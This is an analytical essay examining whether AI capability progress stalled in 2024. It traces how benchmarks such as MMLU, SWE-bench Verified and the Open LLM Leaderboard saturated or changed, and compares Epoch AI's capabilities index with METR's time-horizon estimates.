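The most obvious alternative explanation for the rise is that prompts may have become harder. The rise remained when the researchers controlled for language, subject and difficulty, and it also appeared among easy English prompts. However, the data contained no prompt text, so they relied on difficulty labels assigned by a language model. People may have asked for harder things in ways those labels missed.

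Lovely points out that ordinary users ask questions that older models already handled well. Users who do get better answers may also come to expect them, so their satisfaction can stay flat while the models improve.

### Separate votes for coding and agents

Arena's organisers have dealt with the mixing problem by ranking models in coding and mathematics using only the votes on those subjects. Easy questions on other subjects no longer dilute those results, which is how the o1 models could lead in mathematics while trailing overall.

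By October 2025, LMArena had also added separate rankings for other kinds of work. In WebDev, models build web pages and small applications; in Search, they look things up online; and in Copilot, they suggest code inside a programmer's editor. Every WebDev prompt requires the model to make something, and the voter can try out the result. A model that is much better at building software should therefore gain far more in WebDev than in the general text ranking.

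People can judge only what they notice. A voter can see that a button doesn't work, but probably won't find a security flaw or discover that the code will be hard to change later. Votes on conversations are also a poor way to assess the long jobs that agents do. In the data that Chiang and colleagues collected up to January 2024, the average conversation had 1.3 turns and the average answer was about 200 words, far less than an agent needs to repair software.

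## How did the standard tests change between 2024 and 2026?

Tests that could measure agents' progress already existed when people began to talk of a plateau. Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench, the software-repair test, in October 2023, and other researchers released GAIA and WebArena the same year. GAIA asks questions that an assistant answers by browsing the web and using other tools, and WebArena has agents do errands on working copies of websites. Yet in mid-2024, as Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* pointed out, the leading AI companies were still marketing their models with MMLU and HumanEval, although most models had levelled off at around 90% on them.

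Agent tests entered company announcements gradually. Anthropic had a private test of coding agents when it released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. OpenAI's scores for o1 that September came from exams, mathematics and programming contests. In October, Anthropic's addendum for the new Sonnet gave results on SWE-bench Verified, TAU-bench and OSWorld alongside MMLU and GPQA. The original SWE-bench was a year old by then, and had been about six months old when Marcus wrote his April post.

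Some of the delay was justified. The best model in the first SWE-bench paper solved about 2% of the problems, so companies had little to gain from advertising their scores. Many of the tasks were also unfair, and OpenAI didn't publish the checked version until August 2024.

Agent tests are also difficult to run. For MMLU, a model only has to pick a letter, but an agent needs a working computer environment for every task, and each test has its own format and scoring. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* that connecting m tests to n agents often takes m × n separate pieces of software. They built a shared format that needs only m + n, which for 80 tests and 22 agents means 102 pieces instead of 1,760. Even with this format, they spent more than $300,000, or about a dollar per attempt, running eight models through 54 tests with two harnesses per model and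 three attempts at each task.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models, started a public leaderboard in 2023 because its researchers couldn't reproduce the scores that developers were publishing. The researchers ran every model themselves, using the same questions in the same order. By June 2024 they had evaluated about 7,500 models, and the tests were becoming less useful. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons for replacing all the tests.

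Models had reached roughly human level on MMLU, HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and ARC (a school science quiz unrelated to ARC-AGI). Some newer models had apparently trained on test questions or very similar ones, especially from GSM8K. Some tests also had faults. The software that scored GSM8K treated a colon as the end of an answer, which lowered the scores of models that gave long explanations. Several models scored zero on GSM8K for this reason but then did quite well on harder mathematics.

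Version 2 of the leaderboard had six tests:

- MMLU-Pro, the harder MMLU with up to ten options per question.
- GPQA, the very hard science questions.
- MATH, but only the most difficult level.
- BIG-Bench Hard, 23 kinds of task on which early language models did worse than people, from evaluating logical expressions to detecting sarcasm.
- MuSR, computer-generated puzzles of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries.
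- IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions about form, such as including a given keyword.

Hugging Face also changed how it averaged the results, so that a model got no credit for what it could have scored by guessing:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − chance) / (100 − chance)

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. When scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, a raw score of 30% becomes 6.7. Before this change, a multiple-choice test on which every model was more or less guessing could look easier than a mathematics test that some models could partly do.

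The new tests left models plenty of room to improve. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct, averaged 43 out of 100, and the second, from Meta, averaged 37. But none of the six tests let a model use tools, or take an action and see the result.

Hugging Face would have found it hard to do otherwise. The leaderboard ran on spare time on the company's research computers, and anyone could submit a model. Running 7,500 models once through a 500-task test would come to nearly $4 million at Shi and colleagues' average cost, although small open models are cheaper to run than the ones they used.

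The scoring software made errors again in version 2. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that it had rejected some correct mathematics answers because of their formatting, so Hugging Face re-marked 3,751 submissions in February 2025. The average score on the mathematics test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

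On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's website that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". In the post, burtenshaw praised the many leaderboards that other people now maintained, recommended GAIA's for agents, and suggested that sharing the work is more sustainable than relying on one company. The evaluation team's page, Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*, lists the leaderboard as an archived project that had evaluated over 11,000 models. Neither page gives a reason for the retirement. Saturation may have played a part. That May, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said that it was becoming harder to tell which model was best as traditional benchmarks became saturated (Nolan, 2025, *It's getting harder to tell which company is winning the AI race*), though he was talking about the industry in general.

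Under the retirement post, an unhappy user objected that the leaderboard "just needs to change evaluation datasets every few months".

### Harder questions or different ones

New or harder questions would not have shown whether models were getting better at taking actions. New questions every few months would have reduced the problem of memorised answers, and harder ones would have kept scores well below the maximum.

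Harder questions of the same kind lower the current success rate, which leaves more room for improvement. But if no task requires tools, such tasks contribute nothing to the score, however hard the other questions become.

Version 2 of the leaderboard mostly made the old tests harder. Hugging Face's plots show that models with high MMLU scores also tended to do well on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and that MATH scores mostly rose with GSM8K scores. Five of the models near the top of the new ranking had held similar positions in the old one. MuSR and IFEval differed more from the old tests, since few of the old questions required a model to keep track of a long story or follow a list of instructions.

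Making a test harder can also change what it measures. MMLU-Pro has many more questions where reasoning helps than MMLU. Someone who switched to MMLU-Pro in June 2024 would have been better prepared to measure o1's gains in reasoning that September, but not the October Sonnet's improvement at repairing software.

Shi and colleagues found that a test's difficulty and novelty are only loosely related. They checked how well rankings of models on other tests predicted each test's ranking. BigCodeBench, a difficult set of programming tasks, was largely predictable. FinanceAgent and LabBench, which test specialised work in finance and biology, were much less predictable. StrongReject, which tests how models deal with harmful requests, was easy but added information the other tests didn't provide.

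The researchers also found that a single factor accounted for most of the variation in scores, which seems to favour the old tests. Each test outside the 12 they picked had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of those 12. If models that are better at one thing are better at nearly everything, a knowledge test ought to track progress about as well as a test of agents.

But their models ranged from the small, cheap GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.4, and almost any test will rank models that different in the same order. The plateau argument concerns successive leading models, which are much closer together. Close models can rank differently on different tests, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and the June Sonnet did on MMLU and SWE-bench Verified. A correlation of 0.7 also leaves about half of the variation in ranks unexplained.

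### Launch announcements in 2025

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned when they announced new models in 2025, a total of 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. It ranks each benchmark's popularity by multiplying the number of developers that used it by the number of releases that mentioned it and taking the square root, so that a company with dozens of releases can't push its favourites to the top.

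The table below sorts the main tests that appear in four lists from 2024 and 2025, except for a few that don't fit any column. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions, MMMU uses questions with images, MMMLU is a translation of MMLU, and HMMT is a mathematics competition. LiveCodeBench and Aider Polyglot consist of coding problems.

| List | Knowledge and science | Mathematics | Coding problems | Work with tools or a whole codebase |
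|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, June 2024 | MMLU-Pro, GPQA | MATH (hardest level) | none | none |
| OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | MMLU, GPQA Diamond | MATH, AIME 2024 | Codeforces | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | MMLU, GPQA Diamond | MATH, AIME 2024 | HumanEval | SWE-bench Verified, TAU-bench, OSWorld |
| The 15 most popular in 2025 launches | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MMMU, SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU, MMMLU | AIME 2025, AIME 2024, MATH, HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench, Aider Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified |

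By 2025, GSM8K and HumanEval had dropped out of the top 15 benchmarks, and MMLU had fallen to tenth place. But most of their replacements were still question-and-answer tests. Only one of the 15, SWE-bench Verified, requires a model to navigate a large codebase, so the typical 2025 launch included fewer tests of agents than Anthropic's October 2024 addendum.

The ranking also depends on who released the model. Among closed models, which their developers keep private, SWE-bench Verified was the fourth most popular test and MMLU was 35th. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, SWE-bench Verified was seventh and MMLU sixth. MMLU came first among the few models whose developers had published everything. So a reader who mainly followed open models would have kept seeing the old MMLU test well after the biggest companies had mostly stopped mentioning it.

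During 2025, announcements mentioned agents' abilities more often, and mathematics, coding and general knowledge less often. Baack and colleagues found 12 benchmarks for strategic planning, all published in 2025. Of the 13 they found for coordinating tools, 12 dated from 2024 or 2025 and none from 2023.

This complicates the idea that companies were simply slow to adopt tests that already existed. That is a fair description of SWE-bench. But most of the agent tests that companies took up in 2025 didn't exist when Marcus wrote his post in April 2024, and Shi and colleagues count more than 200 new ones since the start of that year. (Baack and colleagues also date SWE-bench Verified to 2025, and call it by far the most widely adopted test of that year. OpenAI had actually published it in August 2024, so it had a head start.)

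The tests that replaced MMLU also shifted toward science and mathematics. About a third of MMLU's questions are on science, technology and mathematics, and the rest cover subjects such as history, law and psychology. GPQA Diamond consists entirely of physics, chemistry and biology questions. Humanity's Last Exam is 41% mathematics and 9% humanities and social sciences. Companies present all three as tests of general knowledge or reasoning. Training in reasoning helps most with calculation, so scores on the newer tests can rise quickly even if models improve much less at law or history.

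Baack and colleagues also found that 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release. The most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases, and the fifteenth most popular in only 16%. This makes it hard to follow progress from one model to the next, or to compare companies. MMLU was a poor guide to progress in 2024, but nearly every developer had reported it for years, and no test of agents had been reported so widely for so long.

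Developers don't always agree about what a test measures. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or agents. xAI called it a coding test at first and later listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Criticism of a test seems to have little effect on its popularity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the exam came after that report.

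Companies also write many of the tests themselves. Of the people who wrote benchmarks published in 2025, 49.3% worked in industry and 33.0% at universities. The industry share was 64.5% for the benchmarks that Western developers used.

Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements written for the public, not the longer technical documents that often come with them, so they would have excluded Anthropic's October 2024 addendum. Their data covers only 2025, so it can show that agents became more prominent during that year but not how much had already changed in 2024.

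### How quickly tests wear out

Three studies have counted how many well-known tests were saturated by 2025 or 2026. Akhtar and colleagues found 29 out of 60; Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, found 27 out of 52; and Shi and colleagues found 13 out of 54.

The studies used different definitions. Akhtar and colleagues counted tests with a saturation index of at least 0.7, meaning the top five models had nearly tied. Deveci and Ataman counted a test once any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had reached 80%. Shi and colleagues required more than 90%, and many of their tests were built for agents. The models may have tied at a low score on some of the 29 tests. Some of the 27 may still separate the best models, since scores can differ widely between 80% and 100%.

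Of the 25 tests that no model had passed in Deveci and Ataman's study, 15 came from 2025, eight from 2024, and two were older tests of video understanding. Ten of the unpassed tests therefore predate 2025, so models had passed at most 27 of the 37 tests released before that year, or 73%. That doesn't quite support Deveci and Ataman's conclusion that models had already surpassed nearly all of them. The newest tests can also be expected to be the hardest, since people usually design new tests around things that current models can't do.

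Deveci and Ataman also noticed that companies tend to report a test less often, or drop it, once their models score highly on it. This is sensible, because customers learn very little from another score of 95%, but it means that launch announcements mostly feature tests with room for a large gain. Because tests disappear at about the point where their scores level off, a series of announcements can make progress look steadier than it was, whereas a chart of MMLU can make it look flatter.

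To find features that help a test last, Akhtar and colleagues compared 14 properties of each benchmark with its saturation index. Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older tests were more saturated, though the trend was weak. The index was high for 42.9% of tests less than two years old and 54.5% of those over five years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

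Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index uses the number of questions to set how big a gap between models has to be to count. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88%, cutting the test from 10,000 questions to 100 raises the index from 0.82 to 0.98, even though the scores are identical. The pattern is not a discovery about how AI models improve, but the advice to write more questions is sound because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

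Several popular remedies made no detectable difference:

- Keeping the questions secret.
- Asking for written answers instead of offering options.
- Including several languages, once the researchers allowed for the fact that multilingual tests are newer.

Only eight of the 60 tests kept their questions private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from privacy. But privacy can only prevent memorisation, so scores on a private test will still approach the maximum if models get better at working out the answers. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than tests written by crowds of paid workers, but the crowd-written tests were also older, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the two effects.

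None of these remedies fixes broken questions, which can make a test look further from its ceiling than it is. Shi and colleagues found this problem while assembling Harbor-Index, a short, difficult test for agents. They began with 6,627 tasks from their 54 benchmarks and kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded at most a third of the time. An AI model and then human reviewers checked the remaining tasks and found that roughly a third of the hardest candidates were broken. In four tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark, for example, the converted version never triggered the events that the scoring software was waiting for, so every attempt ran out of time whatever the agent did.

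After repairs, 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks remained. The best system Shi and colleagues tried, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the company's own Codex harness, passed 28% of them. They had chosen tasks that leading models failed, so the low score doesn't show how well agents do typical work. But it leaves room to measure improvement, and checking the tasks makes it more likely that the remaining failures are due to the models rather than to flaws in the tasks.

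### The end of SWE-bench Verified

In 2025, SWE-bench Verified was the most popular test of agents in launch announcements. OpenAI, which had created it, stopped using it in February 2026, only 18 months after its release. By comparison, MMLU had been in use for almost four years when Hugging Face took it off the leaderboard.

Its scores had not simply reached their maximum. Shi and colleagues describe competitive coding problems as nearly saturated, but list software repair among the areas where models were still improving quickly. One of OpenAI's reasons was the risk that models had seen the public fixes in training.

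Other people kept using the test, including Epoch AI, which upgraded its own set-up in the same month.

Harder tests of the same type can have the same faults. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to remove tasks with unstated requirements, but Shi and colleagues' reviewers found such a task in the newer SWE-bench Pro. It checked for particular labels and log messages that the instructions didn't specify, so a correct repair would fail.

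## Was the 2024 plateau real or produced by the tests?

People who argued about a plateau in 2024 had to compare models on whichever tests the companies chose to report. In 2025, researchers published two measures that allow a better comparison because they place models from 2023 and 2024 on the same scale as later ones: METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. On both measures, the best models improved little between March 2023 and May 2024, then a great deal over the next seven months. The slowdown that Marcus described in April 2024 was therefore probably real, but by autumn, when talk of a wall peaked, the flat scores were mostly due to the tests.

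### How the index joins different tests

Companies drop old tests once their models reach the top of them, and many early models never took the newer ones. As a result, there is often no single test on which to compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the Epoch AI paper behind the index, gets round this by using models that took several tests to link the tests together. It assumes that

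expected score = σ( slope × (capability − difficulty) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Each model has one capability number, and each test has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The slope controls how fast the expected score rises as models become more capable. The software fits all these numbers together so that the expected scores are as close as possible to the recorded ones.

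Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. A model's capability is three units above the difficulty of the first test and two units below the difficulty of the second, so it should score 95% and 12%. A new model is one unit more capable and should score 98% and 27%. Someone who looked only at the easy test would see a gain of three percentage points, and someone who looked only at the hard one would see a gain of 15. Either result would lead the software to the same one-unit gain. (With a slope of 1, a unit is the same as a gain of 1 in log-odds.)

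A test can also stay flat because its slope is low. If the slope were 0.1, a model that scored 50% would reach only 52.5% after the same one-unit gain, even though it had plenty of room to score higher.

The scores determine only the relative distances between the models and tests. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes only models with at least four benchmark results, and it recalculates everything when new results arrive, so the values of old models shift slightly. GPT-4, for example, had 125.8 in an edition that ran to December 2025 and 126.2 in September 2026. I use the September 2026 data below unless I say otherwise.

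The software doesn't use models' release dates, but its capability estimates for successive models still rise roughly in a straight line over time. This is some reassurance that the links between tests are sound.

### What a single number leaves out

If a model learned to book train tickets and none of the tests involved anything similar, its ECI would stay the same. If one of forty tests did, its ECI would rise slightly, and the software would treat the rest of the improvement on that test as error.

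Claude 3.5 Haiku was better than the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at repairing software but worse on knowledge tests. Its ECI is 127.4, below Sonnet's 130, so Haiku's advantage in programming doesn't show in the index.

Still, a single index captures much of the variation in benchmark scores. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the index, though the lowest was 0.46. These correlations are bound to be fairly high, since each benchmark contributes to the index and the models range from very weak to very strong.

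Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for what remains after removing this general ability. It uses principal component analysis, which first finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation. The first sum accounted for about half the variation and gave every test a positive weight. The second gave positive weights to tests of agents, such as OSWorld, and negative weights to tests of video, images and very advanced mathematics.

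The author thought this looked like "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" A colleague recognised it as a description of Claude. The five highest-scoring models on the second dimension were all Claude models, and the top two were the October and June 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two versions of GPT-4o were among the bottom five.

The second dimension was only "borderline significant", and Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models. Some other researchers have found one underlying ability and others three, and *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement partly to the changing set of models they tested. But the finding matters for 2024 because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading models of that summer, were near opposite ends of this dimension, so the choice of tests affected which looked better and by how much.

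### March 2023 to May 2024

GPT-4 entered the index at 126.2 in March 2023. By May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the best score had risen to only 128.8, a rate of a little over two points a year. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led for roughly a year, and no later model has led for a third as long.

The index had been rising faster before that. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's data, which included older models, it rose about seven points in a year, from 118.6 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 125.8 for GPT-4.

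These values are uncertain, though. The 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and from 124.2 to 130.7 for GPT-4o. Epoch AI also lists an updated GPT-4 from June 2023 at 121.9. The update may have made the model worse, but the scores of the two versions differ by more than the gain over the following year. If 121.9 were right for both versions, the frontier would have risen about seven points between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, or six points a year, with hardly any slowdown.

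METR's tasks provide a separate check. In January 2026, METR published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of the original 170. It estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 (interval 1.6 to 6.9) and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo (interval 1.6 to 7.5). The estimate for GPT-4o was 5 or 6 minutes, depending on which of two software systems METR used to run the tasks, and the two intervals together run from 3 to 12 minutes.

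A ceiling effect can't explain this lack of progress, because the models were failing most of the tasks. In METR's original results, GPT-4 had an average score of 36% and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo had 37%. A shortage of agentic tasks can't explain it either, since many of the tasks involve using tools over many steps.

Marcus saw little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and he was probably right about those models, although MMLU would have shown little difference even if they had differed more. It is harder to tell whether the laboratories had stopped making progress, because both measures date a model from its release. If a company spent the year training a better model, neither measure would have reflected that progress until the model came out.

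### June to December 2024

METR's January 2026 post gives no new horizons for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview or o1, so all the horizons in the table below come from METR's first series. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that series covers models from 2019 to November 2025. Its horizons for the early models are longer than those in the revised series, so its figures aren't comparable with the 3.5 and 3.6 minutes above.

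| Model | Release | ECI (90% interval) | Horizon in minutes, first series (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | 5.4 (2.5–9.7) |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 (122.1–128.9) | 6.4 (2.9–12.9) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 (123.0–128.8) | 6.6 (3.2–12.2) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) | 9.2 (4.2–18.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 (fixed) | 18.7 (9.5–34.4) |
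| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 (132.2–139.3) | 22.2 (11.6–40.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) | 29.6 (14.0–59.1) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 39.2 (17.6–84.4) |

(Epoch AI's copy of METR's data labels the GPT-4o that METR tested as the November 2024 version. That version's ECI is 129.4, so the difference hardly matters.)

The best ECI score rose from 128.8 to 142.7 between May and December. That was more than five times the gain of the previous 14 months, in half the time. OpenAI's o1-mini had already reached 136.6 in September, so the best released model was almost eight points ahead of GPT-4o when The Information reported on OpenAI's disappointing Orion model in November. But on MMLU, even the full o1 was only 2.8 percentage points ahead of GPT-4o.

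Which model ended the lull depends on the measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 1.2 points above GPT-4o on the ECI, but its time horizon was twice as long. o1-preview then gained almost six points on the ECI but added less than four minutes to the time horizon. In October, the new Sonnet had a longer time horizon than o1-preview but a lower ECI score. We'd expect this from the second dimension in Epoch AI's analysis, where the Claude models are stronger as agents than their general scores suggest. METR used a slightly different harness for o1, and according to Epoch AI for o1-preview too, which may also have affected their time horizons.

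The intervals for neighbouring models in the table overlap a good deal, which makes the order of the models look more doubtful than it is. METR's intervals account for how the results might have differed with another selection of tasks, but every model here faced the same tasks.

Reasoning models account for only part of the rise. Without them, the best ECI score still rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.2 in December, and GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 in February 2025. That is about 11 points a year, or five times the rate between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

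GPT-4.5 came from scaling up pretraining, so its score also bears on the claim that bigger pretraining runs were yielding smaller gains. It scored almost nine points above GPT-4o, a substantial improvement. But the index measures only test performance and doesn't adjust for the computing power used in training. OpenAI may have needed far more computing power for each of those points than for earlier ones, as the November reports implied.

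### When did progress speed up?

Epoch AI tried to date the change with data from December 2021 to December 2025. It took the 17 models that had set a new record on the index and fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, testing 5,000 possible dates for the bend. In the best fit, the bend fell on 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 afterwards, which Epoch AI reports as 90% faster growth.

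The size of the speed-up is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio between the two rates. Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, and a line with a bend scored better than a single straight line in 80% to 90% of them, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the more complicated model.

The April 2024 date also makes it harder to credit reasoning models with the acceleration, because o1-preview didn't come out until September. The interval for when the acceleration began runs from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before that release.

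An error in the data may have made the bend appear too early. The analysis includes Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3, dated May 2024. In the September 2026 data, the May 2024 version of that model scores 127.2, and a version released in September 2024 scores 132.7. The earlier analysis may therefore have dated the September version's score to May. Moving that point four months later would probably move the bend later too.

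The same method gave a smaller acceleration (40%) for METR's time horizons and dated it to October 2024, just after o1-preview. But the table shows that horizons had already doubled with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. In its revised data, METR reports that the horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards and every 89 days from the start of 2024 onwards. So few leading models come out in any one year that a single release can shift the apparent turning point by months.

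Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to a cutoff date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits past data well but predicts badly.

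The researchers applied the curves to four measures: the ECI, METR's revised time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and a coding test called WeirdML V2. On the first three, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held when Epoch AI adjusted for companies releasing models more often, which can make progress look faster than it is. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the researchers can't determine a precise rate.

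Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On the day o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models was already almost five points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

The gap between 14 and 6 points a year is partly due to the different periods the two lines cover. The slower line runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, so it averages the lull of 2023 and early 2024 with the much quicker progress that followed. From May 2024 onwards, the non-reasoning models improved at about 11 points a year, not far below 14. That figure is rough because it comes from less than a year of data and starts at a low point, but it suggests that something besides long chains of thought was also speeding up progress.

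Epoch AI acknowledges that its labels cover several changes that happened within a few months of each other. Developers were using more reinforcement learning after pretraining, giving models more computing power to answer with, and training them to write out their reasoning. If the increase in reinforcement learning came first, progress could have sped up before o1 without any model that reasoned at length.

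### The test that showed no acceleration

WeirdML V2 tests how well models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. A single straight line fitted its results best, with no sign of faster progress when reasoning models arrived.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's rules may explain why its scores show no speedup. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Developers had not been concentrating on work under such tight restrictions, so their new training methods may have helped less. Progress on WeirdML may also have sped up in a way the data can't show, since only about a year of results predates reasoning models.

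WeirdML scores kept rising, so the result isn't evidence of a plateau, but it does count against the idea that reasoning models sped up progress on everything. Epoch AI points out that the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately worked on. Progress may not have accelerated in areas where answers are harder to check.

### Did the newer tests create the acceleration?

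Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the acceleration could come from the tests themselves. The apparent turning point in 2024 coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but also with the release of many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where those models are strongest.

Suppose a new model gains two units at reasoning and none at recalling facts. An index will rise by about one unit if reasoning tests make up half its weight, and by about 1.8 if they make up 90%. If the share of reasoning tests grows from half to 90% while models improve at a steady pace, progress will appear to accelerate. This can happen even if every score is correct, because changing the mix of tests changes the meaning of "general capability".

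Lewis found some evidence for this in the slopes. Tests released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older tests do, and about twice as steep when he removed a feature of the calculation that pulls slopes towards zero. The newer tests therefore separate models more sharply, as they would if they matched the newer models' particular strengths. WeirdML V2, which has a lower slope and showed no acceleration, also fits his account.

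Lewis makes a similar argument about METR's time horizons. METR combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. Small gains in reliability compound over a long task, so steady improvement would look slow while models were working on the short tasks and faster once they reached the long ones. If he is right, the time horizons and the ECI share a distortion, and their agreement on 2024 is weaker evidence than it appears.

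This could affect the lull as well as the acceleration. Single decisions made up 39% of METR's original tasks, and GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had average scores of 36% and 37%. If these models got most of the short tasks right and most of the long ones wrong, they were close to the boundary between the two groups, where differences between them may have been hardest to measure with METR's tasks. Some of the flatness in 2023 could then come from the test too.

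Lewis calls his evidence "far from conclusive". The steeper slopes and the WeirdML result would also appear if reasoning models had brought a real and sudden improvement in mathematics and code. And if the old tests had too few reasoning questions and the new ones have too many, a fairer index would still have risen during 2024, but less steeply.

Some comparisons avoid the changing mix because they use the same test throughout, such as AIME, where o1 has a large lead over GPT-4o. On METR's original tasks, the average score rose by one percentage point in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo, and by 19 points in the eight months from there to o1. Lewis's argument about the join might account for part of the 19-point rise, but the models did complete many more of the same tasks. His objection is therefore strong against precise claims such as "90% faster", but much weaker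 against the claim that models improved a lot in 2024.

### How much depends on the scale?

In theory, a five-point gain on the ECI means the same anywhere on the scale, but Lewis argues that this is true only because Epoch AI assumed a particular curve. He compares the index to IQ. Psychologists can show that one person scores higher than another, but the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because of how they built the scale.

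Lewis reports that the Rosetta Stone paper also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve (0.868 against 0.864, where 1 is a perfect fit). Changing the curve would stretch some parts of the index and squeeze others. This would mostly preserve the order of the models but might change conclusions about rates of progress.

Time horizons have a natural unit, but they raise a similar problem. In the first series, the horizon grew by about 34 minutes between GPT-4 and o1, then by about 250 minutes between o1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Progress in 2024 would look almost flat on a chart that shows all three models in minutes, but rapid on one where each doubling takes up the same space.

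Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, a horizon of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. He finds this absurd and prefers to count doublings, partly because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty.

Measured in doublings, the horizon still grew slowly in 2023 and early 2024, then faster. It grew by 0.3 doublings in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo, and by 2.6 doublings in the eight months from there to o1. To make the two periods look equally fast, we'd need a scale on which the step from 5.4 to 6.6 minutes counts for more than the step from 6.6 to 39. The ECI would likewise have to be stretched to several times its length between 126 and 129, but not above 129. Such a scale is possible,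 but nobody has given a reason to adopt one.

### Did the gains extend beyond the tests?

A model can also do better on a benchmark without becoming much more useful. Epoch AI warns that developers may optimise for particular tests, and says there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than others. Phi-4, the small Microsoft model that Clark warned his readers about, has an ECI of 131.0, higher than GPT-4o's 128.8, though Phi-4's interval is 125.3 to 132.4, so the order may be wrong. The ECI combines many benchmarks, but this doesn't solve the problem if a developer has trained for many of them.

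METR's tasks cover a narrower range than the index. METR calls this an important limitation in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), since all the original tasks involved software engineering or research, and AI abilities vary greatly between kinds of work. It tried to estimate trends in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, but much of that data was less reliable.

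Even in software, longer horizons have not brought matching gains in productivity. Lewis points out that horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026. In studies of working programmers over the same period, METR first found that AI slowed them down by 20% and later found, with many caveats, that it sped them up by 20%. These figures are for later models than o1, but they are a reason not to assume that the sevenfold growth in horizons between GPT-4 and o1 made models seven times as useful.

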